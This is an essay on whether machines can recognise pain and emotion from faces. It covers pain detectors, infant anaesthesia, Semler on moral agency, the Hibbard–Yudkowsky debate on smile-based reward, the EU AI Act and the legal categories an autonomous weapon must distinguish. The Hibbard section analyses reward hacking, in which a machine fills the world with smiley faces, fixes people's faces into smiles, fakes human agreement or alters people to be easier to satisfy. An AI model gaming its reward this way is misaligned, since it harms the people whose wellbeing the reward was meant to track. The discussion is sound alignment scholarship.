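Pain is harder to detect in the faces of hospital patients than in those of healthy volunteers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, filmed 61 people in intensive care at rest, during daily care and during medical procedures. They warn that the standard action units can fail in such patients because of their illnesses and differences in facial texture. The oncology review reports that a network designed to find action units reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.77 in critically ill patients. Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, tried a real-time system on 50 patients recovering from surgery. It first calibrates itself to each patient, which should help with someone whose brow is always low. Culture and lighting also cause errors,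 according to *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems* (2026).

Even 90% accuracy would cause problems on a ward. Suppose a patient is in pain for 100 minutes out of 1,000, and the software is right 90% of the time whether or not he is in pain. It raises 90 correct alarms, misses 10 painful minutes and raises 90 false alarms during the other 900. Half of its alarms are false, so nurses may well start to ignore them.

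Developers often intend pain detectors for people who cannot describe their pain, such as older adults with severe dementia. *SynPAIN* (2025) introduces a set of computer-generated faces for testing detectors on this group, and shows that existing detectors perform very differently across demographic groups. These differences had not shown up in smaller, less varied datasets. Ethical limits make real pictures of pain scarce, so Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025), in *Pain in 3D*, generated 82,500 images of 2,500 invented people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

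More varied pictures should make pain detectors fairer. But the people in these pictures do not exist, so none of them is in pain. A PSPI of 12 can still be correct for one of these faces, because the score describes only the face. To infer pain from the score, somebody has to know that the face belongs to a creature that can suffer and that the expression has its usual cause.

### Operating on infants without anaesthesia

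Doctors have made that mistake about real patients. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. They typically gave the baby a drug that stopped it from moving, sometimes with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. In 1985, surgeons in Washington gave a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, a paralysing drug and nothing for pain when they operated to close a blood vessel near his heart. He died some weeks later, and the practice became a public scandal after his mother, Jill Lawson, found out what had happened.

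It is easy to see that babies react to injury. When a nurse pricks a newborn's heel for a blood test, the baby screws up its eyes, cries and pulls its foot away. Many doctors once regarded this as a reflex in a nervous system too immature for pain, and said the baby would not remember it anyway. They also feared that anaesthetic drugs would kill small, sick babies. That fear was a serious moral consideration, since an infant in pain is still better off than a dead one, but doctors needed evidence about the drugs to know whether it was justified.

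In a trial published in 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand, then a young doctor at Oxford, and his colleagues randomly divided 16 premature babies who needed the same operation as Jeffrey Lawson into two groups of eight. All of them received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and one group also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl released far more stress hormones and had more circulatory and metabolic complications afterwards. In 1992 Anand and Paul Hickey reported on 45 newborns who had heart surgery. None of the 30 who received deep anaesthesia died, compared with 4 of the 15 who received lighter anaesthesia.

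Hormones, like grimaces, are only indirect evidence of pain, so a determined sceptic could have called the hormonal response a reflex too. The trials were persuasive partly because they made this doubt matter less. If deeper anaesthesia protected babies, safety was no longer a reason to withhold it, whether or not they felt pain.

A pain classifier would not have helped much. If its engineers had trained it on facial movements, it would have detected a strong grimace, and the surgeon would have called the grimace a reflex. If they had trained it on pictures that surgeons had labeled "pain" or "no pain", it would have learned to label newborns "no pain". People erred in what they inferred from the crying and in how much risk they would accept to prevent possible suffering.

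### Awake but unable to move

Surgery on adults can produce the opposite error. Paralysing drugs block the signal from nerve to muscle but leave consciousness intact. If the anaesthetic runs out or the dose is too low, a patient can wake up and feel the incision but be unable to move even an eyelid. Because her face doesn't move, her PSPI is 0 however good the camera is.

A British and Irish audit published in 2014 estimated that patients reported such awareness after about 1 in 8,000 general anaesthetics that included a paralysing drug, and about 1 in 136,000 that did not. These reports probably understate the problem, because some people wake up and forget. Anaesthetists can check for awareness by inflating a cuff around one forearm before they inject the paralysing drug, which keeps the drug from reaching the hand, and then asking the patient to squeeze. In an international study from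 2017, 12 of 260 patients squeezed on command soon after doctors inserted a breathing tube, and some signalled that they were in pain.

A good anaesthetist works from the causes of pain instead of waiting for a grimace. She knows what the surgeon is cutting, which drugs the patient has received and when they will wear off, and she gives more before the patient can suffer. A machine could do some of this with data from the drug pumps and the operating schedule. It would need reliable inputs to tell whether the word "pain" applies, so the application claim still holds, but none of those inputs would be a perception of pain.

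The babies in Anand's first trial were paralysed too. Anyone watching them during the operation would have had no grimace to dismiss.

### Robots with a stake of their own

Other writers think a machine that scores faces or checks drug doses does not understand why pain matters, and that it would have to feel something to understand harm. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose a robot that would feel something and would judge what is good or bad for others by starting from what is good or bad for itself.

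The robot has a kind of physiology, made up of simulated hormones and internal variables that it must keep within limits (its battery charge, for instance). On top of this they build four basic emotional states. Hope and fear are expectations of good and bad events, while frustration and relief follow when those events do not happen. The value of the robot's overall state is:

V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

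After an event, the value of the robot's new state is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If it expects a friendly reaction worth 2 and gets an angry one worth −3, its new state is worth −5. In the same scheme, shame and pride are the expectation of other people's blame or praise.

The robot then learns from watching others. Suppose it sees one person hit another, who cries out. It detects the cry and the pained face, maps them onto its own values, and lowers the value of hitting, as if it had hit the person itself and got that reaction. It infers who caused the harm from the timing and direction of the movements. It also learns the effects of actions and infers other people's goals, so that it can step in to help. Balkenius and colleagues expect these abilities to develop through long contact with people, somewhat as they do in a child, and claim that the result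 would be a true moral agent within the limits of its experience.

The proposal is an outline, and no robot has been built or tested from it. The robot is meant to feel anger or compassion, but the proposal specifies only quantities and procedures, and a program could subtract frustration from hope without feeling either. So even a working version would not show that feeling is necessary. It might show that a robot behaves better when it has needs of its own, which is an interesting but different claim.

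The practical weakness is that the robot's lessons depend on visible reactions. If it watched surgeons cut a patient who was paralysed but awake, it would see no reaction and would not lower the value it gave to cutting. In an operating theatre in 1975, it would have seen adults respond calmly to a baby's injury. Watching can also teach the wrong lesson. Balkenius and colleagues themselves cite a classic experiment in which children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to do the same.

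They acknowledge several of these limits. Their robot has no language and would struggle to learn why raising a flag upside down might be terrible in some communities. Its morality would depend on the people around it in its formative years. They say it could learn to do what it thinks is right, but philosophers are still discussing what is ultimately right. Bennett and Maruyama's agent had the same difficulty.

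### People who have never felt pain

If nobody can understand pain without having felt it, people born unable to feel it should be bad at recognising it in others. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* with patients who have congenital insensitivity to pain. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post about the study, describes twelve patients and a large comparison group. The patients did not grimace, pull away or report discomfort when the researchers pricked them, pinched them, pressed hard on them or applied heat of 50°C.

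Each participant did three main tasks:

| Task | What participants judged | How the patients compared |
|---|---|---|
| Described situations | How much events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt, from 1 to 10 | No different |
| Faces | Whether and how strongly faces showed pain | Very similar |
| Accident videos | How much a fall or sprain hurt, from 1 to 10, with no visible or audible reaction | Lower and more varied ratings |

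The videos showed accidents such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar and a boxer badly straining his ankle. Danziger and colleagues found that patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but found no such link in the comparison group. They concluded that people can perceive and empathise with pain without ordinary experience of it, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing.

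The Psychologist reports that, in a later brain-imaging study by Danziger's group, patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective when they watched videos of painful events. The researchers thought these patients might be imagining the other person's emotional situation because they could not simulate the sensation of pain.

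The results count against the strongest version of the claim, that nobody can recognise pain without having felt it. The patients had presumably learned from other people what hurts and what a hurt person looks like, and a machine could learn that too. But their lack of experience made pain harder to recognise when the usual signs were absent, as they are in someone who is paralysed. The patients knew from other people that drilling a tooth hurts, but found it harder to judge an unfamiliar fall from the fall alone. A machine might fill this gap with records of how much pain people reported after thousands of similar injuries, though it would still depend on people who could feel pain and report it.

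Twelve patients are too few to settle much. Unlike a machine, they can also be frightened, lonely or sad, even though they feel no physical pain. The study therefore cannot show what a being that had never felt anything would understand.

### Semler's argument

The philosopher Jen Semler thinks such a being could still be a moral agent. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she uses "consciousness" to mean the felt quality of experience, such as the way pain hurts. She agrees that a moral agent must be able to use information in memory and reasoning, but argues that it can have the four capacities moral agency requires without feeling anything.

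One requirement for moral agency is the capacity to act intentionally. This takes beliefs, desires and intentions, but believing that Switzerland is a country, for example, doesn't feel like anything. Another requirement is possession of moral concepts. Semler says we apply a third-person concept of pain when someone else is in pain. An agent that lacked only the knowledge of how pain feels would still know how pain affects what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees and compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person who can measure colours but misses part of what "red" means. Semler replies that this standard for having a concept is too demanding.

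The agent must also respond to moral reasons. People notice pain by seeing or hearing it, by thinking a situation through or by being told, and Semler argues that it doesn't matter how one gets the information. She separates noticing pain from knowing that it counts as a reason. Someone may know that he should not hurt people and yet be poor at reading their faces. The remaining capacity, moral understanding, is the ability to explain why an act is wrong, follow other people's explanations and reach the right conclusion in a similar new case. These are abilities to reason, and she thinks none of them requires feeling.

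Psychopaths can often work out what other people feel without sharing the feeling. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola takes their behaviour as evidence that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their moral failings may come from other defects, such as poor self-control.

The best reply to Semler comes from Carissa Véliz, who supervised Semler's doctorate. Véliz claims that an agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, from which it can understand the rest, but she does not claim that we must have experienced every kind of pain to empathise with it. The study of people who feel no pain does not refute this claim, since they know other kinds of suffering.

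Semler doubts that the kernel contributes much to moral understanding. Ordinary sadness does not tell someone what depression is like, and people can see that hurting an octopus is wrong without being able to imagine how it suffers. But the people in these examples have all felt something, and those who cannot imagine the octopus's experience may still know from their own lives what it is to want a sensation to stop. Semler accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain what a little pain of one's own adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

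The history of infant surgery supports Semler's position on recognising pain. Surgeons who had felt plenty of pain themselves still wrongly denied that newborns suffer, and measurements that any machine could have taken helped to change the practice. Véliz has the stronger case on why anyone would take those measurements. A being that had never felt anything would have to accept on trust that stress hormones in a baby's blood might indicate something terrible. It is hard to test whether that trust amounts to understanding, because a machine could give the right answers either way.

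In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. She also argues that a future machine could be a moral agent and still be unsuited to some roles in the moral community because it feels nothing. One such role might be keeping a frightened patient company, even if the machine never misjudged his pain.

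## Happiness read from faces and voices

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines learn to detect happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that more capable machines then do whatever raised the detector's reading. This tied recognising a feeling to acting on it much more closely than a program that scores pain, which leaves the decision about treatment to somebody else. Few proposals have made a machine's morality depend so heavily on perception, and the argument over this one lasted more than a decade.

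### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a century. He did not think Asimov's laws would restrain them, because laws are ambiguous and a very clever machine might look for loopholes as a lawyer would. He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward.

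Hibbard proposed a reward system built in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from human expressions. Engineers would then build the trained recogniser permanently into more complex machines as the source of their reward, so that a contented face would reinforce whatever the machine had just done. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and act on those predictions.

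Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, their average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the unhappiest one dies. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at what was then the Singularity Institute, objected that a machine could collect this reward without making anyone happy. In an email, Hibbard (2003) quotes an early version, in which the machine replaces people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In both versions, the machine seems to work well at first because, while it is weak, it can get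 smiles only by pleasing people.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would develop a detailed model of human life. It would associate happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He pointed out that a baby loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, but that those simple values grow into a rich attachment to her as a person. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

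Evolution has given babies many drives and dispositions in addition to a smile detector, and we do not know which of them turn a liking for smiles into love. Hibbard needed some reason to expect the same development in a machine that had only the detector.

When the draft chapter appeared, Hibbard made a different argument. In an email of 5 June 2006, he predicted that anyone able to build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, which "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Richard Loosemore later made a similar objection in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

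Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as somebody wants. In an email of 12 June 2006, he agreed that a superintelligence could easily distinguish a smiley from a smiling human. Even a trivial program can do that by checking whether two pictures have the same pixels. But the pictures themselves don't show which differences should matter. The same check would also separate a picture of a smiling woman seen from the left from one of the same woman seen from the right, and Hibbard wanted the machine to treat those two pictures alike.

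### Sixteen images and 65,536 categories

Yudkowsky (2008) supported this answer with a counting argument in *Magical Categories*. For example, if an image is two pixels wide and two pixels high, and each pixel is either black or white, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible images. A category either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories. One of them contains the images with exactly two black pixels, but most have no short description and are arbitrary lists of images.

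A teacher who has one category in mind labels 10 of the 16 images that exist. A category that fits her labels can include or exclude each of the other 6, so 2^6 = 64 categories remain possible. For any unlabelled image, 32 of them include it and 32 exclude it. Although she has labelled well over half of the images, her labels alone give the learner no reason to prefer either answer for the next one.

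LessWrong's *superexponential conceptspace* shows that, in general, *n* yes-or-no properties allow 2^*n* possible descriptions and 2^(2^*n*) possible categories. Yudkowsky's larger example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. A million labelled photographs would still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) categories that fit all of them.

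A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a preference for some categories over others before it sees any labels. If the learner of tiny images considers only rules about a single pixel, such as "the top left pixel is black", it has just eight rules to choose from, and three well-chosen labels can single out the right one. But it can never learn "exactly two black pixels", because that isn't one of its eight rules. Yudkowsky (2008) makes the same point about good days for tennis in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. Four facts about the weather allow 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 categories. Only 109 of those categories fit the simple format that his example learner uses, and "sunny or warm" is not one of them.

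Counting shows that the labels don't determine the category by themselves, but it doesn't show that a particular learner's bias will lead it to a bad one. To show that, we need to know how the learner generalises. The same enormous numbers apply to cats, yet software learns to recognise cats well from a tiny fraction of all possible pictures.

Yudkowsky illustrates a bad bias with a story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 correctly. But when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their tank photographs on cloudy days and all their forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their own test missed this because its photographs followed the same pattern.

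Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network. Yudkowsky replied that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photographs. That is probably true of a network trained only on those photographs, but one that had already seen millions of other pictures would have a better idea of what people usually photograph and label. A superintelligence would presumably have seen even more.

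The labelled examples for smiles might include human smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. A category that includes molecular smiley faces fits these labels as well as one that excludes them. We reject the smileys without hesitation because we know what the machine is for. Yudkowsky notes that someone sorting artworks might just as readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

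### The 2004 revision

Hibbard had already changed his design by the time of the email exchange. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) replaced the recogniser that engineers would fix in advance with a set of learning processes that would keep relearning who is human and when they are happy. These processes would be rewarded when people agreed with them. A second set would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded when people were happy by the first set's current standard.

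The new version also gave long-term happiness much more weight than immediate pleasure, and unhappiness more weight than happiness. Hibbard suggested continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible score, to remove the incentive to let miserable people die. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he described the goal as long-term life satisfaction, and dismissed as absurd the idea that such a machine would fill the world with smiling dolls.

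In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard explained why he expected relearning to work. He argued that people agree about most classifications, because otherwise they could not understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine that is rewarded for agreeing with people would therefore learn to classify as they do, at least where they agree. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human.

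Yudkowsky thought the revision only moved the problem, because a machine rewarded for agreement still has to classify some events as agreement. In his 2006 email, he imagined the machine building tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories*, he imagined it making vast numbers of things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to produce.

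Relearning would help with ordinary change. If people began to wear implants that altered their faces, a fixed recogniser would gradually become less accurate, while Hibbard's would adapt. But the machine counts the agreement of only those it currently recognises as people. Once it admits a mannequin to that group, the mannequin's painted smile counts as agreement to admit others like it. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky (2006) raised a related worry about the 2001 design, that by the time the machine can make smileys, a few frantic human frowns will count for little against an enormous number of tiny smiling faces.

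People could guard against this by having a group outside the machine's control decide who counts as human. This would be a sensible protection as long as the machine could not influence or replace the group. The boundary of "person" would then depend on an institution as well as on the recogniser.

### Terri Schiavo

The molecular smiley is strange but easy to judge, since nobody who wants people to be happy would count it. Yudkowsky's other example, the case of Terri Schiavo, divided people. Schiavo, a woman in Florida, suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped in 1990. She could breathe without a machine but needed a feeding tube, and most of the doctors who examined her diagnosed a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may be awake but shows no awareness. Her husband said she would not have wanted to live like that. Her parents disagreed, and the dispute lasted years.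 Doctors removed the tube for the last time in March 2005, and she died 13 days later.

Yudkowsky asks what a machine could learn about the Schiavo case from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. It could become extremely good at telling the living from the dead. But no ancient Greek lived for years with a brain as damaged as Schiavo's, so nobody labelling those pictures would have had to consider whether a body can outlive the person, or who may speak for someone who cannot speak. Because these questions did not affect any label, the machine could not learn about them from any number of such labels.

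People disagreed about Schiavo in 2005, so a machine that kept learning by asking them, as a supporter of Hibbard could suggest, would have heard conflicting answers. Hibbard claimed only that a machine would follow a consensus where one existed. To produce the labels the machine needed, people would first have to argue about the medical facts, her earlier wishes and the value of a life without awareness.

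Terri Schiavo's parents released video clips in which she seemed to smile at her mother, and many viewers took this as evidence that she knew who was there. Her doctors regarded such movements as reflexes. The autopsy found that her brain had shrunk to about half its expected weight and that she had been blind. A good smile detector could have correctly detected a smile even though she very probably felt no happiness.

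### Smiles as a proxy for happiness

A detector that finds a smile on Schiavo's face has correctly learned to recognize smiles. The mistake is to treat every smile as a sign of happiness. In the story about the tanks, by contrast, the network learned the wrong category. More labelled photographs can correct a detector that confuses smiles with bared teeth, but they cannot make every smile a sign of happiness.

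Yudkowsky grants, for the sake of argument, that Hibbard might teach a machine to recognise exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. A weak machine would please people to get smiles. A powerful one could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and then make copies. This would not be a mistake by the machine, since those would be real human smiles and it was only supposed to produce smiles.

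Smiles can be a good proxy for happiness until somebody tries hard to produce them. In a care home where staff only watch, residents who smile more may well be happier, and counting smiles would be a fair way to compare two activities. But if a robot earned a point for every minute of smiling, a concert might bring 20 points, a visit from a grandchild 30, and a drug that relaxes the face into a grin 600. The robot would choose the drug, the one option for which smiling doesn't indicate happiness, so a less capable robot that had never thought of the drug would do less harm.

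Hibbard's final position supports this part of the objection, though he did not put it that way. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he withdrew his proposal because a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify them to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot.

His own example is harder to deal with than the smileys. The modified people might be satisfied in every sense, so a perfect recogniser of life satisfaction would detect no problem. Anyone who objects has to say that their satisfaction is not the only thing that matters, or that nobody had a right to change them this way. A better recogniser would not supply either judgement.

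### Replies from the success of deep learning

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, took Hibbard's side on one point in the comments under *Magical Categories*. He agreed with the post that maximising happy faces was a bad goal, but he thought a superintelligence would not mistake smiling faces for happy people, because intelligence depends on forming deep and reliable abstractions. The tank network had started from scratch with a few biased examples, whereas Legg expected a machine with wide experience to form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. He thought engineers could then "open up its 'brain'", find those models and make them its goals.

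Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the right one for a given thing. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and a commodity. If someone with half their face burned off smiled, a superintelligence would know that the case was unusual, but its intelligence would not determine whether to count the expression as a smile. Legg admitted he wasn't sure about the burned face himself. Another commenter argued that some abstractions are better than others, whatever one's goals, because they make better predictions. A machine that has to predict people will need a concept of happiness, much as it needs a concept of mass to predict falling objects.

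This last argument has held up well. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made a similar one in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Image generators had learned from examples to produce faces that people take for photographs, even though nobody could write down everything that makes a picture look like a human face, and a slight error can make the result monstrous. She suggested that machines might learn human values just as well, though these are complicated too.

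A year later, Matthew Barnett drew a stronger conclusion in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had learned from text much of what people care about and could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as humans do as very hard to obtain. Barnett thought engineers now had something close to that function, and that the writers who had expected otherwise should acknowledge it.

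Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said he had always expected a very capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it act on that understanding. A con artist may know exactly what would make his victim happy and use that knowledge to rob her. Similarly, a machine could predict perfectly which outcomes people would call good and still have acquired a different aim in training.

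The record partly supports each of them. *Magical Categories* describes the "real problem" as communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", and Barnett's complaint about this seems fair, because systems trained on examples have learned far more of those boundaries than the essay suggests they would. But Yudkowsky had already written in 2006 that a machine does not inspect its own code and hand it back when it does the wrong thing. He also told Legg in 2008 that a machine that could tell smiles from happiness would still pursue smiles if Hibbard had rewarded smiles.

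Producing faces like Grace's also differs from pursuing a goal. An image generator usually produces faces similar to those it has seen, while a machine with a reward searches for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like the examples. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran this kind of search against a network that recognised objects well. They found images that look like television static to people, but which the network identified as a robin or a cheetah with more than 99% confidence. Later networks are better, but researchers have kept finding ways to fool them.

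This evidence counts against Hibbard's claim that an accurate recogniser would not be fooled, because the network was accurate on photographs of the world but could still be fooled by someone trying to raise its score. It also suggests that Yudkowsky's smileys are a little too recognisable, since a machine searching for the highest score might end up with patterns in which no human would see a smile.

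Legg's last step, finding a concept inside a machine and making it the goal, is still a research problem. If it works, the concept will have to stay accurate under the same kind of search. A model of kindness that is good enough for answering questions may have faults that appear only when a powerful system tries to produce as much "kindness" as it can.

### What a face reveals about a feeling

The exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky mostly assumed that people's expressions show how they feel. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who began with differing views, later reviewed the research on that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But in the studies they reviewed, adults scowled only about 30% of the time when angry, and people also scowl when concentrating. Expressions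 varied between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation.

Smiles also have a social use. In a 1979 study, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston watched people at a bowling alley. Bowlers seldom smiled while facing the pins, even after a good roll, but often smiled when they turned round to their friends. A camera above the pins would have recorded far fewer smiles than one behind the bowlers.

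Suppose, using invented figures, that a man is happy 30% of the day, and that he smiles during 40% of his happy moments and 15% of the others. He is then happy and smiling 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), and smiling without being happy 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.15). A detector that recognized smiles perfectly and took each one to mean happiness would be right about 53% of the times he smiled (12 / 22.5). It would also miss 60% of his happy moments, because he does not smile during them.

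Other researchers think that Barrett and her colleagues were too pessimistic. In 2021 Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues published an analysis of six million videos from 144 countries. They trained a network to recognise 16 kinds of expression, and found that each tended to occur in similar settings around the world, such as weddings or sports events. About 70% of these associations held across the 12 regions they compared. Barrett pointed out in a commentary that English speakers in India had labelled the network's training videos. The network may therefore have applied one group's view of expressions to everybody else. Even a perfect match between expressions and weddings would not show whether the guests were enjoying themselves.

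In the same year, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled experiments that had recorded people's faces while they felt an emotion, and found that the expected expression was usually absent. Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy replied that it appeared reliably more often than chance. Both claims can be true. An expression that occurs in a minority of cases can interest a psychologist studying whether emotions and faces are connected, but be nearly useless to a machine that has to determine how a particular person feels now.

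These studies are mainly about faces, but Hibbard's machines would also have used voices, body language and long acquaintance with each person. People combine such cues too, and someone who has been married for thirty years may hear from two words on the telephone that something is wrong. More cues should also improve a machine's guesses, but they would still only be signs of the feeling. A machine rewarded for people's happy voices would have a reason to change the voices, even if the people felt no happier.

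### Emotion recognition in use

Developers usually test emotion-recognition software on photographs that people have labelled "happy", "angry" and so on. AffectNet, a widely used collection, has several hundred thousand of these. When two people independently labelled the same AffectNet pictures, they agreed about 61% of the time. Good published systems match the collection's labels about two-thirds of the time. On RAF-DB, a smaller collection for which about 40 people labelled each photograph, the best systems match the labels more than 90% of the time.

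Much of this difference may come from the labels. A vote among 40 people is steadier than one person's opinion, so software can copy it more closely. But, as with the software that scored pain in mice, matching people's judgements does not show that those judgements are right. The tests also cannot support Hibbard's prediction that a recogniser will be more accurate than humans, because they count any disagreement with the human labels as an error. To test his prediction, researchers would need other evidence, such as honest reports from the people photographed.

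Some companies and legislators have taken these doubts seriously. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that claimed to infer emotions from faces, partly because scientists do not agree on what an emotion is. The European Union's AI Act went further and banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work and in schools and universities. The ban, which took effect on 2 February 2025, has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

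The Act's preamble gives reasons very similar to those in Barrett's review: such systems are not very reliable, the signals they read are not specific to one emotion, and results from one group may not apply to another. It also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers. That imbalance would remain even if the software were perfect, so an employee might still have a good reason to object to it reading her mood.

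Outside work and education, the Act permits most emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk, and whoever uses it generally has to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a call centre, which may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, although the ban does not cover using it on customers.

The Act does not count pain or tiredness as an emotion, so the pain scales described earlier fall outside this definition. Detecting an obvious expression such as a smile also falls outside it, unless someone uses the expression to infer a feeling. An employer's camera can therefore register that a cashier is smiling without breaking this particular rule, but the software may not infer that she is happy.

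## Civilians, soldiers and people who surrender

A driverless car has to avoid everyone it detects, but a soldier may lawfully shoot some people and must not attack others, who may look exactly the same. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human involvement once someone has activated it, would have to make the same distinction. People have argued for well over a decade about whether a machine could do this, and the argument is partly about perception and partly about what the legal categories mean.

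### The legal tests

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflict. By November 2008, 168 states had joined it. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts that deliberately attacking civilians is illegal.

The Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, a rule that lawyers call the principle of distinction. Combatants are members of the armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains. A civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a population that has spontaneously taken up arms against an invader. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take "a direct part in hostilities".

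A combatant can also gain protection. Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"), meaning that he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He keeps this protection as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises his condition or *should* have recognised it in the circumstances.

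The treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held five meetings with legal experts to clarify it, and its legal adviser, Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

1. The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
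2. It causes that harm directly, in one causal step, or is an integral part of an operation that does.
3. Its design is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

Someone who steals an army's equipment to sell it may fail only the third condition. A worker in an ammunition factory fails the second, because other people must transport and fire what she makes. Preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it count as part of the act. In civil wars, the guidance treats a member of an armed group as a fighter only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning his lasting role in the group involves direct participation. The group's recruiters and financiers normally remain civilians.

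The guidance is not binding, and the experts disagreed about parts of it. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts its approach to direct participation with that of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. Two armies following their own lawyers' advice could therefore label the same training photograph differently.

### What a sensor can register

| Question | What a sensor can register | What it cannot register |
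|---|---|---|
| Is he a combatant? | Uniform, insignia, equipment | Whether he belongs to the armed forces |
| Is this civilian taking a direct part? | A weapon, a vehicle, digging beside a road | What the act is for and which operation it belongs to |
| Does he have a continuous combat function? | Repeated appearances with armed men | His role in the group |
| Is he surrendering? | Raised hands, a white flag, a dropped rifle | Whether he means it |
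| Is he too badly wounded to fight? | Blood, posture, lack of movement | Whether he could still defend himself |

The law helps the case for perceptual grounding here because it makes people display their status. The Protocol requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack. A fighter who cannot do this because of the nature of the conflict must carry his weapons openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for it. Medical units display the red cross, and dams and nuclear power stations may display a row of three bright orange circles. A classifier could learn to recognize these signs from photographs.

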